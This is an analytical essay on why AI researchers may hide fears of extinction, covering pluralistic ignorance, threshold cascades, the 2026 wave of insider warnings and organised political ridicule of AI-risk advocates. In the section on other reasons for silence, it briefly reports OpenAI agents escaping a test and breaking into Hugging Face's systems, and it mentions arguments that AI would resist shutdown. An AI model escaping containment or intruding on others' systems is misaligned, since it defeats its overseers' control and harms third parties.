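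When many people do this, they mislead one another. The result is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do. Imagine an institute with 100 researchers, 40 of whom are worried about AI. If they have little to fear from speaking, 30 of the 40 might say so, and everyone would know that the worry was common. If fear of ridicule keeps all but four of them quiet, a colleague who goes by what people say will think that 4 per cent are worried. The 36 who keep quiet may make the same mistake. Each knows why she is silent, but takes the others' silence as a sign that they are calm. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a similar error among Princeton students, who were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

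Pluralistic ignorance then makes people even more reluctant to speak. A researcher who thinks 4 per cent of her colleagues agree with her will expect more laughter and fewer allies than one who thinks 40 per cent do. Some of the four who had spoken may stop, which makes the view look even rarer. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the *spiral of silence*. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the ‘Spiral of Silence’* describes the underlying tendency of people not to speak up about policy, even among family, friends and colleagues, when they believe few share their view.

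On average, people are only slightly more willing to express a political opinion when they think others support it. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between perceived support and willingness to speak up. In a group where half feel supported and half speak up, that correlation means that about 55 per cent of those who feel supported speak up, against 45 per cent of the rest. The correlation was no weaker online than offline.

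The largest correlation, 0.34, came from conversations with family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which people meet in their own lives. By the same arithmetic, that is 67 per cent against 33. Conversations among staff at an AI laboratory may resemble these more than they resemble arguments between strangers, since colleagues see each other daily and AI is their work, but nobody seems to have measured the effect there.

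A correlation also doesn't show which way the influence runs, since timid people might underestimate how much support they have. In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes partly addressed this by surveying the same people three times about unemployment. He related changes in the climate of opinion to changes in what they were willing to say, and his results support the idea that the process unfolds over time.

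These studies are about feeling outnumbered, which can happen without any mockery. *What Do We Fear?* comes closer to ridicule, with an experiment on the punishments people expect for voicing a minority opinion. Participants were more willing to voice one offline than online, and expecting a personal attack could explain the difference. On social networks, where the audience often includes people who matter to them, they held back because they expected to lose control of how the audience would react. An advocate who posts about extinction under her own name risks losing control of the reaction in the same way.

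### Ten researchers and their thresholds

A correlation of 0.10 is weak, but it could still be enough to silence a profession, because a small change in willingness to speak can have a large effect when people are watching each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of collective behaviour in which each person has a *threshold*, the number of other people who must act before that person will.

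If ten researchers are all worried about AI and each has a different threshold from 0 to 9, all ten will speak. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks whatever the others do, her example is enough for the one with a threshold of 1, those two are enough for the one with a threshold of 2, and so on. But if the second researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2, only the first speaks, because each of the others needs at least two people to speak first.

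| Case | Thresholds | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| A. Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B. One threshold in A rises from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| C. Ridicule raises every threshold in A by 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |
| D. A shocking event lowers every threshold above 0 in B by 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| E. As B, but the others count the first speaker as two people | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

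The average threshold rises only from 4.5 in case A to 4.6 in case B, yet the number of speakers falls from ten to one. Ridicule raises thresholds because the first few people to speak attract most of the laughter, while the tenth is less exposed. A shocking event lowers them by making the worry sound less eccentric. A respected speaker can have the same effect as several ordinary ones, as in case E, where she alone is enough to get both researchers with a threshold of 2 to speak.

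Someone who saw only case B would think that one researcher in ten was worried, when all of them were. But a sudden rush of warnings does not prove that everyone who joined it had been secretly afraid. Once nine colleagues have declared their alarm, the tenth may do the same because staying silent has become awkward, whatever he believes.

The model is also too easy to apply, because nobody can observe a threshold, and after any outburst of public worry one can invent thresholds that would have produced it. To show that ridicule had kept people quiet, we would need evidence from outside the model, such as what those people said in anonymous surveys or to their friends before they spoke in public.

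### Climate scientists and the fear of alarmism

Climate science gives the closest measured parallel. Critics have long accused climate scientists of alarmism, and many of the scientists' older projections can now be compared with what happened. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed such comparisons and concluded that scientists had tended to be too cautious. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, had under-predicted at least some key features of global warming, particularly in its reports on the physical science. Brysse and colleagues also noted over-predictions, but fewer. They called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and explored it in cases such as Arctic ozone depletion and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

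Their suggested causes include the norms of science itself, such as restraint, dispassion and moderation. A scientist who has absorbed these norms will hesitate over a dramatic result even if no one has ever ridiculed her. The under-predictions are therefore evidence that a profession accused of alarmism can err in the opposite direction, but not that the accusations caused the error.

RealClimate (2019), a site run by climate scientists, was unconvinced by the thesis. It argued that the examples, including a failed 1992 prediction of Arctic ozone depletion, show that scientists prefer what they can quantify to what they can only reason about qualitatively. It also pointed out that the thesis gives anyone attached to "a particularly exciting doomsday mechanism" a convenient reason to discount every scientist who disagrees. AI-risk advocates face the same temptation to dismiss all sceptical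 researchers by assuming they are secretly afraid.

Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, puts more of the blame on critics. In a 2015 article, which he summarises in *Seepage* (Shaping Tomorrow's World), he, Oreskes and three colleagues argued that talking points about uncertainty had affected climate scientists themselves. They called this "seepage" and proposed several ways it could happen, even to scientists who know the talking points are false and are rebutting them. Scientists who know that others think them alarmist may tone down their findings to avoid confirming the stereotype. They may overestimate how many people share the doubts they keep hearing. They may also believe that propaganda affects others more than themselves, and so fail to guard against it.

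University of Bristol's *How climate science denial affects the scientific community* describes the result as a habit of overstating uncertainty and under-communicating knowledge. In Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*, Lewandowsky also gave an explanation that applies directly to ridicule. He said that scientists are already reticent and become more so if they know that people will attack them as alarmists. He added that some also receive hate mail or have complaints sent to their institutions, which is harsher than a joke.

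The article uses general findings from psychology to explain why scientists might give way to such pressure, but it does not measure how many have. *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, collects reactions from people in the field. Andrew Dessler, of Texas A&M University, said the results struck a chord with him, while Richard Betts, who led work on climate impacts at the UK Met Office, wrote a lengthy critique. Seepage would be even harder to show among AI researchers, because measurements will eventually reveal whether a sea-level projection was too low, but no record exists against which to check a probability of human extinction.

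### AI researchers before 2026

His colleagues' silence seems to have misled Krueger early in his career. Before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he attributed their confidence mainly to the field's culture. He also observes that people often dismiss the danger because no safe experiment could settle whether a system would kill everyone. The lack of such an experiment justifies being uncertain about the danger but not ignoring it.

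This is pluralistic ignorance only if the researchers around Krueger were hiding their worry. He mostly doesn't claim that they were, and he thinks many of them didn't know the arguments. He has recalled elsewhere that open mockery had become less common by about 2016. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would tell them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would reply politely and describe their own research. He thought they were simply uninterested, though some of them may have been too embarrassed to ask more.

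In the threshold model, a speaker counts as several people only to those who respect her. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013, but some people in deep learning, then the field's rising approach, saw him as a representative of an older kind of AI. His example did little to make the subject respectable among them.

### Coxon's resignation

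On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he thought that OpenAI did not grasp what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic did but believed it must build the technology because nobody else would act responsibly.

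Coxon describes preference falsification when he claims that senior people choose careful words for the press but admit their fear in private. This would not be pluralistic ignorance inside the companies, because people who confide their fears to each other know that others share them. If he is right, the people unaware of these fears were the journalists, politicians and members of the public who heard only the careful version. That is consistent with ridicule as a cause of the caution, since outsiders are more likely than fellow researchers to laugh at talk of extinction. But Coxon named nobody, so the people he meant have had no need to confirm or deny his claim.

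Colleagues began to support Coxon almost immediately. Timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) show that Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post about private fears. When Zeteo recorded the figures, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and Coxon's post had 24.1 million. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said that Coxon's resignation announcement drew more than 110 million views and that Hubinger's support had made the warning "vastly more explosive". His support probably carried more weight than an ordinary speaker's because he was a current employee in charge of research on the problem.

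Within a day, several others had spoken:

- **Anna Wang**, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers".
- **Samuel Marks**, of Anthropic, wrote that employees were generally more concerned the more senior they were.
- **Drake Thomas**, also of Anthropic, said he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.
- **Jason Wolfe**, of OpenAI, was less certain. He did not know how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

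Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. He said his job had been to think about how to prevent that. Zeteo listed nine people, including Coxon, who had spoken out like this within 72 hours, and asked what had taken them so long.

Their statements look like a cascade in Granovetter's sense, because they came quickly and because Wang and Turner described beliefs that were already common rather than newly formed. Wang and Marks said they were writing in a personal capacity, which suggests that they saw some risk in speaking. However, most of these people worked at Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and several worked on preventing disasters, so their statements don't show what a typical engineer thinks.

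The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* reports that Marks's posts included a letter from more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Since the letter already had so many names, many employees had probably been willing to express concern before Coxon resigned. They were asking for something milder than he was, though, and they signed as a group, which helps people with high thresholds because nobody has to go first.

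Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has since released interviews with current and former AI lab employees about their personal views on existential risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI-risk advocate who writes the newsletter thezvi, observes that such interviews tend to be with former staff. He attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current employees, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. The interviews show that some insiders are afraid, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the people who agreed to talk may also have been unusually worried.

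Mowshowitz calls the wave of statements a "preference cascade", in which each person who reveals a hidden view makes it easier for the next. One of his later examples is Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. O'Callahan said he had enjoyed the work and loved the people. His announcement may have been easier after Coxon's, but it does not show that he had been hiding his opinion until then.

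The cascade may have reached Congress too. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told the magazine *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, about six representatives came to a meeting he had planned with one, and they asked how much time was left and what they should do. A politician who might have felt foolish asking such questions alone could now ask them with colleagues present.

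### The spring of 2023

Something similar had happened three years earlier, when the head of a leading AI company endorsed an opinion that had drawn laughter in a White House briefing room two months before. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement on the risk of extinction. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, more than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Kevin Scott.

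The public release of GPT-4 that March had shown many people how capable AI had become. Hinton then left Google at the start of May, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He was in his seventies and had won computing's highest award, so mockery could do little harm to his career. The statement was easy to sign because it gave no probability or date, both of which Hubinger later volunteered.

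OODA Loop, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, wrote that a once extreme view had become "a mainstream talking point". The article also quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal: "Ghost stories are contagious." If she was right, people were catching a new fear from each other rather than admitting to one they already had, which is the silence theory's explanation.

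There is evidence both of new fear and of worry that researchers had previously kept to themselves. Hinton's fear was new, since he said he had changed his mind after thinking that AI more intelligent than people was decades away. But the median answer in AI Impacts' surveys was 5 per cent both in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and in autumn 2023. The typical researcher's private estimate had apparently changed little while the public debate changed a great deal, as we should expect if the events of spring 2023 mainly made an existing worry easier to voice. A median can hide movement, especially when many people choose round numbers like 5 and 10, but these results give little support to the idea that panic had spread among researchers.

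Part of what Coxon revealed in 2026 was already public, because the 2023 statement had shown that some heads of AI companies took extinction seriously. Insiders had not been fully candid about how likely and how near they thought extinction was, and a short joint statement had let them leave that out. The statement did not end the ridicule either. Popular Science's headline suggested that the statement might be hype, and critics later suspected the same of Coxon.

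### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Employees also have reasons for silence unrelated to ridicule. A laboratory may forbid them to discuss their work, their friends may work there, and their shares may be worth millions. In May 2024 Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision that could cancel departing employees' shares, and said the company had never used it.

Comparing current and former employees can help separate the effect of employer pressure from that of ridicule. Resigning frees people from their managers and some of their obligations, but they are still as easy to mock. So if former employees speak far more freely, as Mowshowitz suggests, employer pressure probably matters more than fear of ridicule. The comparison is imperfect because the employees most frightened of AI may also be the most likely to leave. Employers' rules also can't explain why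 academics, who are free to say what they like about AI, would soften their warnings.

A company can also have commercial reasons to sound calm. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic responded to the warnings by stressing that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. That would be a natural reply from any firm whose staff had just said its product could kill people, even if AI-risk advocates had never been ridiculed.

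Insiders may also have spoken in September because they had learned something new. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Marks cited such escapes in support of Coxon. Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes him as adding that he was honestly not sure. So Clark was not following Coxon's example, and by his own account he had not been hiding an old fear. Turner's case is different because he had left DeepMind before the break-in and had already been working on how to stop AI from killing everyone.

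New evidence and silence could both be part of the explanation. An incident like the one in July could persuade one researcher that AI is dangerous and make it easier for another to say what she had thought for years. It could affect listeners in the same way. Fortune (2026) suggests that the public was more receptive to Coxon's warning because people were already anxious about data centres and jobs. The article's writer had never seen a story like this come up in her group chat with other reporters, none of whom covered technology. An arts and culture reporter in the chat asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

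Many people in the industry don't warn about extinction simply because they don't expect it. Several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted Coxon's warning. Their reactions included "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated, given how little detail and evidence he offered. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that led to people's deaths.

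Fraser's point would need an answer even without the ridicule, though few advocates claim that such an outcome is inevitable. The computer scientist Cal Newport raised another objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI at all, and someone who agrees with him has no fear of it to hide.

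These replies count against the sweeping version of Coxon's claim, that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone. They can't establish how common his fear is, because the number of people who voice a fear depends on how many have it and how many of those are willing to say so. If 5 per cent of a laboratory's staff speak publicly about extinction, half the staff may be afraid and a tenth of those willing to speak, or only 5 per cent may be afraid and all of them willing. An anonymous survey of each company's staff could distinguish these cases, particularly if staff also guessed what their colleagues thought.

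It should ask the sceptics about pressure too. At a company where senior people believe AI might end the world, an employee who finds the idea ridiculous may be the one who keeps quiet.

Laughter does not always signal disbelief either. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, told the BBC that people in the industry joked partly because the warning was so old. The idea that AI was going to kill everyone had not suddenly occurred to them the week before, he said. Jain had left DeepMind that summer to found an AI safety research company.

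## How ridicule is organised and used in politics

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked how people might use doubt about superintelligence politically. He distinguished *intellectual scepticism*, which seeks a better understanding of a question, from *politicised scepticism*, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His main comparison was with the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that science had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, so governments should not regulate cigarettes. Companies and ideological opponents of regulation later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming, aiming it at officials and the public rather than scientists.

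Baum thought AI companies would have the same motive if superintelligence looked profitable and regulation threatened those profits. The strategy might work even better for AI, because many experts on the danger would also be building the technology, and because nobody can run a decisive experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet. But in 2018 he found only hints of it. Sceptics were not paying for advertisements, and few attacked worried scholars personally. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni quoted a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump, he apologised for it.

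Baum was right about the money and the tone, since opponents of AI regulation now have advertising budgets and seldom apologise. He was less right about the content, because tobacco companies disputed the science, while much of the campaign against AI-risk advocates concerns who they are, who pays them and which country they serve. The industry is also split, with Anthropic funding the side that supports regulation. Baum had allowed for such a split, noting that a company could express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation.

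He took no position on whether the sceptics were right. His comparison can't settle that question, because researchers had measured the link between smoking and cancer, but nobody has measured the chance that AI will destroy humanity.

### From a label to a policy

In an October 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI and crypto czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company chiefly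 responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

Anthropic had supported some state regulation, so the second accusation had some basis. But Sacks gave no reason to think Clark was wrong about AI. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, who wants faster AI development, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In the same week, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also questioned the motives of some safety groups. Several groups told Zeff that Sacks and Kwon were trying to intimidate critics (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

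By November Sacks had a name for his opponents, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He based the accusation on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who wrote Techdirt's columns on "AI panic". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap is almost no evidence of donors' influence, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the billionaire donors' main concern.

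Republicans tried to put a ban on state AI laws in Trump's budget bill, but dropped it in the summer of 2025 after Steve Bannon and other populists objected, according to the press report *AI vs MAGA*. That November the administration drafted an executive order to withhold federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws and have the Justice Department challenge those laws in court, according to a *Washington Post* account carried by the Daily Herald. Trump signed an order along these lines in December. Sacks's attack on Anthropic gave the public a reason to support the policy by claiming that the state laws came from a company's scare campaign. The attack can't explain why the administration adopted the policy, since it had wanted to stop the states well before then.

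### Paying to spread the message

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, started in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its donors. The super PAC planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who want a single national approach to AI. Its spokesman warned against handing America's future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers".

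Little of this money paid for ridicule of AI-risk advocates. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had campaigned on whatever moved voters and left out cryptocurrency. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from a Leading the Future affiliate praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A legislator who expects such advertising against her may drop an AI bill even if nobody has mocked her.

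The mockery comes more from a sister nonprofit, Build American AI. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom a marketing agency working for the nonprofit had approached, reported in *WIRED* that the agency had offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* describes an earlier phase in which lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of their Instagram posts was labelled as an advertisement but at first did not name the sponsor.

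A month later, Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked the network to an X account called "Doomers are dumb". The account appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed to incorporate. In October it switched from general jokes to AI and began arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed anti-AI campaigner who started posting about AI the same day. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the "Jonathan Doomer" account posted a picture of an assault rifle with a threatening caption two weeks before the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home.

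If the link is right, people working for the network were both mocking doomers and posing as a doomer who deserved mockery. The timing is suggestive, especially the shared start date, but it is better evidence that one person ran both accounts than that Build American AI paid for them. In another case, Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, found that Build American AI was paying a firm that used AI "journalists" to attack critics. The super PAC Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

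OpenAI denies funding or directing any of these groups and says Brockman gave his $25 million personally. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future but says he has no part in running it. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, has said that congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's. That is believable, and it would give OpenAI influence whether or not the company directs the super PAC.

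### The campaign of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, senior officials joined the attack. Within a week, Trump had told the head of Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax", and the Pentagon had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

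A memo then circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. He accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a founder of their network. Amodei says he does not belong to the movement. The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not tie any of them to Amodei. Some effective altruists do care about shrimp, but that has no bearing on whether people can control advanced AI.

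Johnston studied the wider backlash in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, picked out dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Every line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston found that the most active accounts overlapped with the White House, Leading the Future, Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm and a few allied groups.

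Johnston belongs to one side of this dispute, and OpenAI had subpoenaed his organisation in 2025. Other reporters independently documented the officials' statements, the memo and the donors to Leading the Future, which supports some of his claims. But they did not show that anyone coordinated the accounts, and his data can't show it either. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of such criticism came from the industry. We would also expect a sudden spike if many people with similar opinions saw the same news. Shared scripts, payments or instructions would be better evidence of coordination.

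Johnston also includes Innovation Council Action, a group whose strength is doubtful. It announced in March that it would spend more than $100 million, and Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported that it had a scorecard ranking lawmakers by their support for Trump's AI agenda. Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group. Its active X account is enough to put it in Johnston's sample.

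Johnston himself names prolific critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who think the fear is hype. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous", though he had invested in an AI company. People can post the same sentence mocking doomers for different reasons. An influencer may be paid $5,000 to read out a script. An investor may have believed for years that regulation ruins industries, and his fortune gives him a reason not to reconsider. A blogger who repeats the investor's jokes may just find them funny.

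Some of the backlash contains real criticism. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* mixes insults with the argument that compliance costs would shut out smaller companies. A later Dossier column objected to MIRI's proposed treaty because the treaty would gather AI chips into declared facilities and restrict some research. Advocates who want governments to have such powers need an answer for people who fear government more than they fear AI.

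### The charge of serving China

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a livestream on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. His guests were two American advocates, Max Tegmark and David Krueger, and two experts from Chinese institutions. Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, wrote that Sanders had let in "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Leamer also shared a post that accused the senator of endorsing America's surrender to China.

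The writer Robert Wright responded in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* that the accusation helps AI companies by discouraging agreements with China and by making any American regulation look like a gift to a rival. Tegmark had told him that companies can make regulators back off by saying "But China!" Wright qualified his comparison with Joseph McCarthy, since Leamer had not tried to get anyone fired and Wright expected nothing like the Hollywood blacklists. But he feared that suspicion would fall hardest on people of Chinese ancestry in American technology, who might stop saying what they think.

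There is a serious objection behind the accusation, whoever raises it. If the United States slows down and China does not, China may take the lead. This is a problem for Sanders's proposed pause on building data centres, and Wright concedes that companies could build them abroad. It is much less of a problem for an agreement that binds both countries. To oppose such an agreement on these grounds, a critic would have to argue that China would cheat or that inspectors could not catch it. The Dossier accuses advocates of wanting both a global deal with China and "unilateral disarmament", but a deal that restrained both sides would not be unilateral.

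As for Sanders's Chinese guests, anyone who wants a treaty with a rival has to talk to the rival's experts.

The same livestream drew mockery from people who had no interest in protecting AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to it, calling it the latest stop on Sanders's "descent into doomerism" (Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*). Both have criticised the industry for years, so this is good evidence that contempt for AI-risk advocates can arise without anyone paying for it.

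### The money behind the warnings

AI-risk advocates have large funders too. Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few effective altruist donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gives through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She concludes that the AI-risk movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and has also funded much work on the benefits of technology. Adelstein thinks Weiss-Blatt's own map shows a more fragmented field than she claims, because groups can share donors and vocabulary without acting together.

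| Group | Aim | Known backers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national regulation | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and others | $50 million raised by February 2026 |
| Meta's super PACs | Influence on state elections | Meta | $65 million announced |
| Innovation Council Action | Trump's AI agenda | Not disclosed | $100 million promised |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | $20 million pledged by Anthropic, $1 million from Amodei |
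| Groups working on existential risk from AI | Research and advocacy | Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and others | Over $1 billion, by Weiss-Blatt's count |

The last figure is the largest, but it covers many years and includes technical research, while most of the other money is for politics. Anthropic also barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

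Some of the philanthropic money has bought access to government. Open Philanthropy has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work on technology in congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow can help draft a bill without registering as a lobbyist. The public should know who pays these fellows, even though Congress is short of technical staff and fellows may disagree with their donors. Critics of Leading the Future ask for the same disclosure.

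The clearest case of hidden organising on the advocates' side is Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI among Trump's supporters. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that staff of the Center for AI Safety helped create it with Joe Allen, a correspondent for Bannon's programme. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump later signed its letter asking him to have powerful AI models examined before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group a fake grassroots movement. Its founders should have disclosed its origins, but their failure to do so doesn't make the signatories fake. Bannon had been fighting the AI industry over state laws since at least the summer of 2025.

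In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng), Andrew Ng, who made the joke about overpopulation on Mars, writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He cites a large British study in which warnings about extinction mostly failed while warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and he expects many more arguments on those two subjects. He also supports a federal law to override state limits on AI development, because one badly designed state law could hold back AI everywhere.

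A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes what appears to be the same study. Researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, with 14 points out of 100. The post also compares the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, which drew about 300 people in London, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

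Ng is right that an advocate who fears extinction but campaigns about water use because it polls well misleads people about her reasons. If she cares about both, she is only choosing what to mention first, as every campaigner does. His complaint applies at least as well to Leading the Future, which runs advertisements about immigration although its donors care about AI regulation. The study is also evidence against the view that advocates talk about extinction to win support, since by its measure extinction is the least effective message they could use.

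### What happened to laws

Showing that a phrase reached officials is much easier than showing that it changed a law. Weiss-Blatt's research reached Sacks, and a year later officials across the administration were attacking effective altruism. Over the same period the administration opposed binding rules on AI. But it had other reasons, including the race with China and a stock market that depended on AI companies (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*), and would probably have opposed such rules even if nobody had ever used the word "doomer".

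Some of the attacks seem to have helped their targets. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and was running for Congress. He was then far from leading a crowded field, and Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* judged that the attention boosted his campaign. The RAISE Act became law anyway and takes effect in January 2027.

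Sledge calculates that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending then went to contested races in the general election. The observers he interviewed think the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have wanted the gratitude of candidates who were sure to win. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation that autumn, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the podcaster Liron Shapira.

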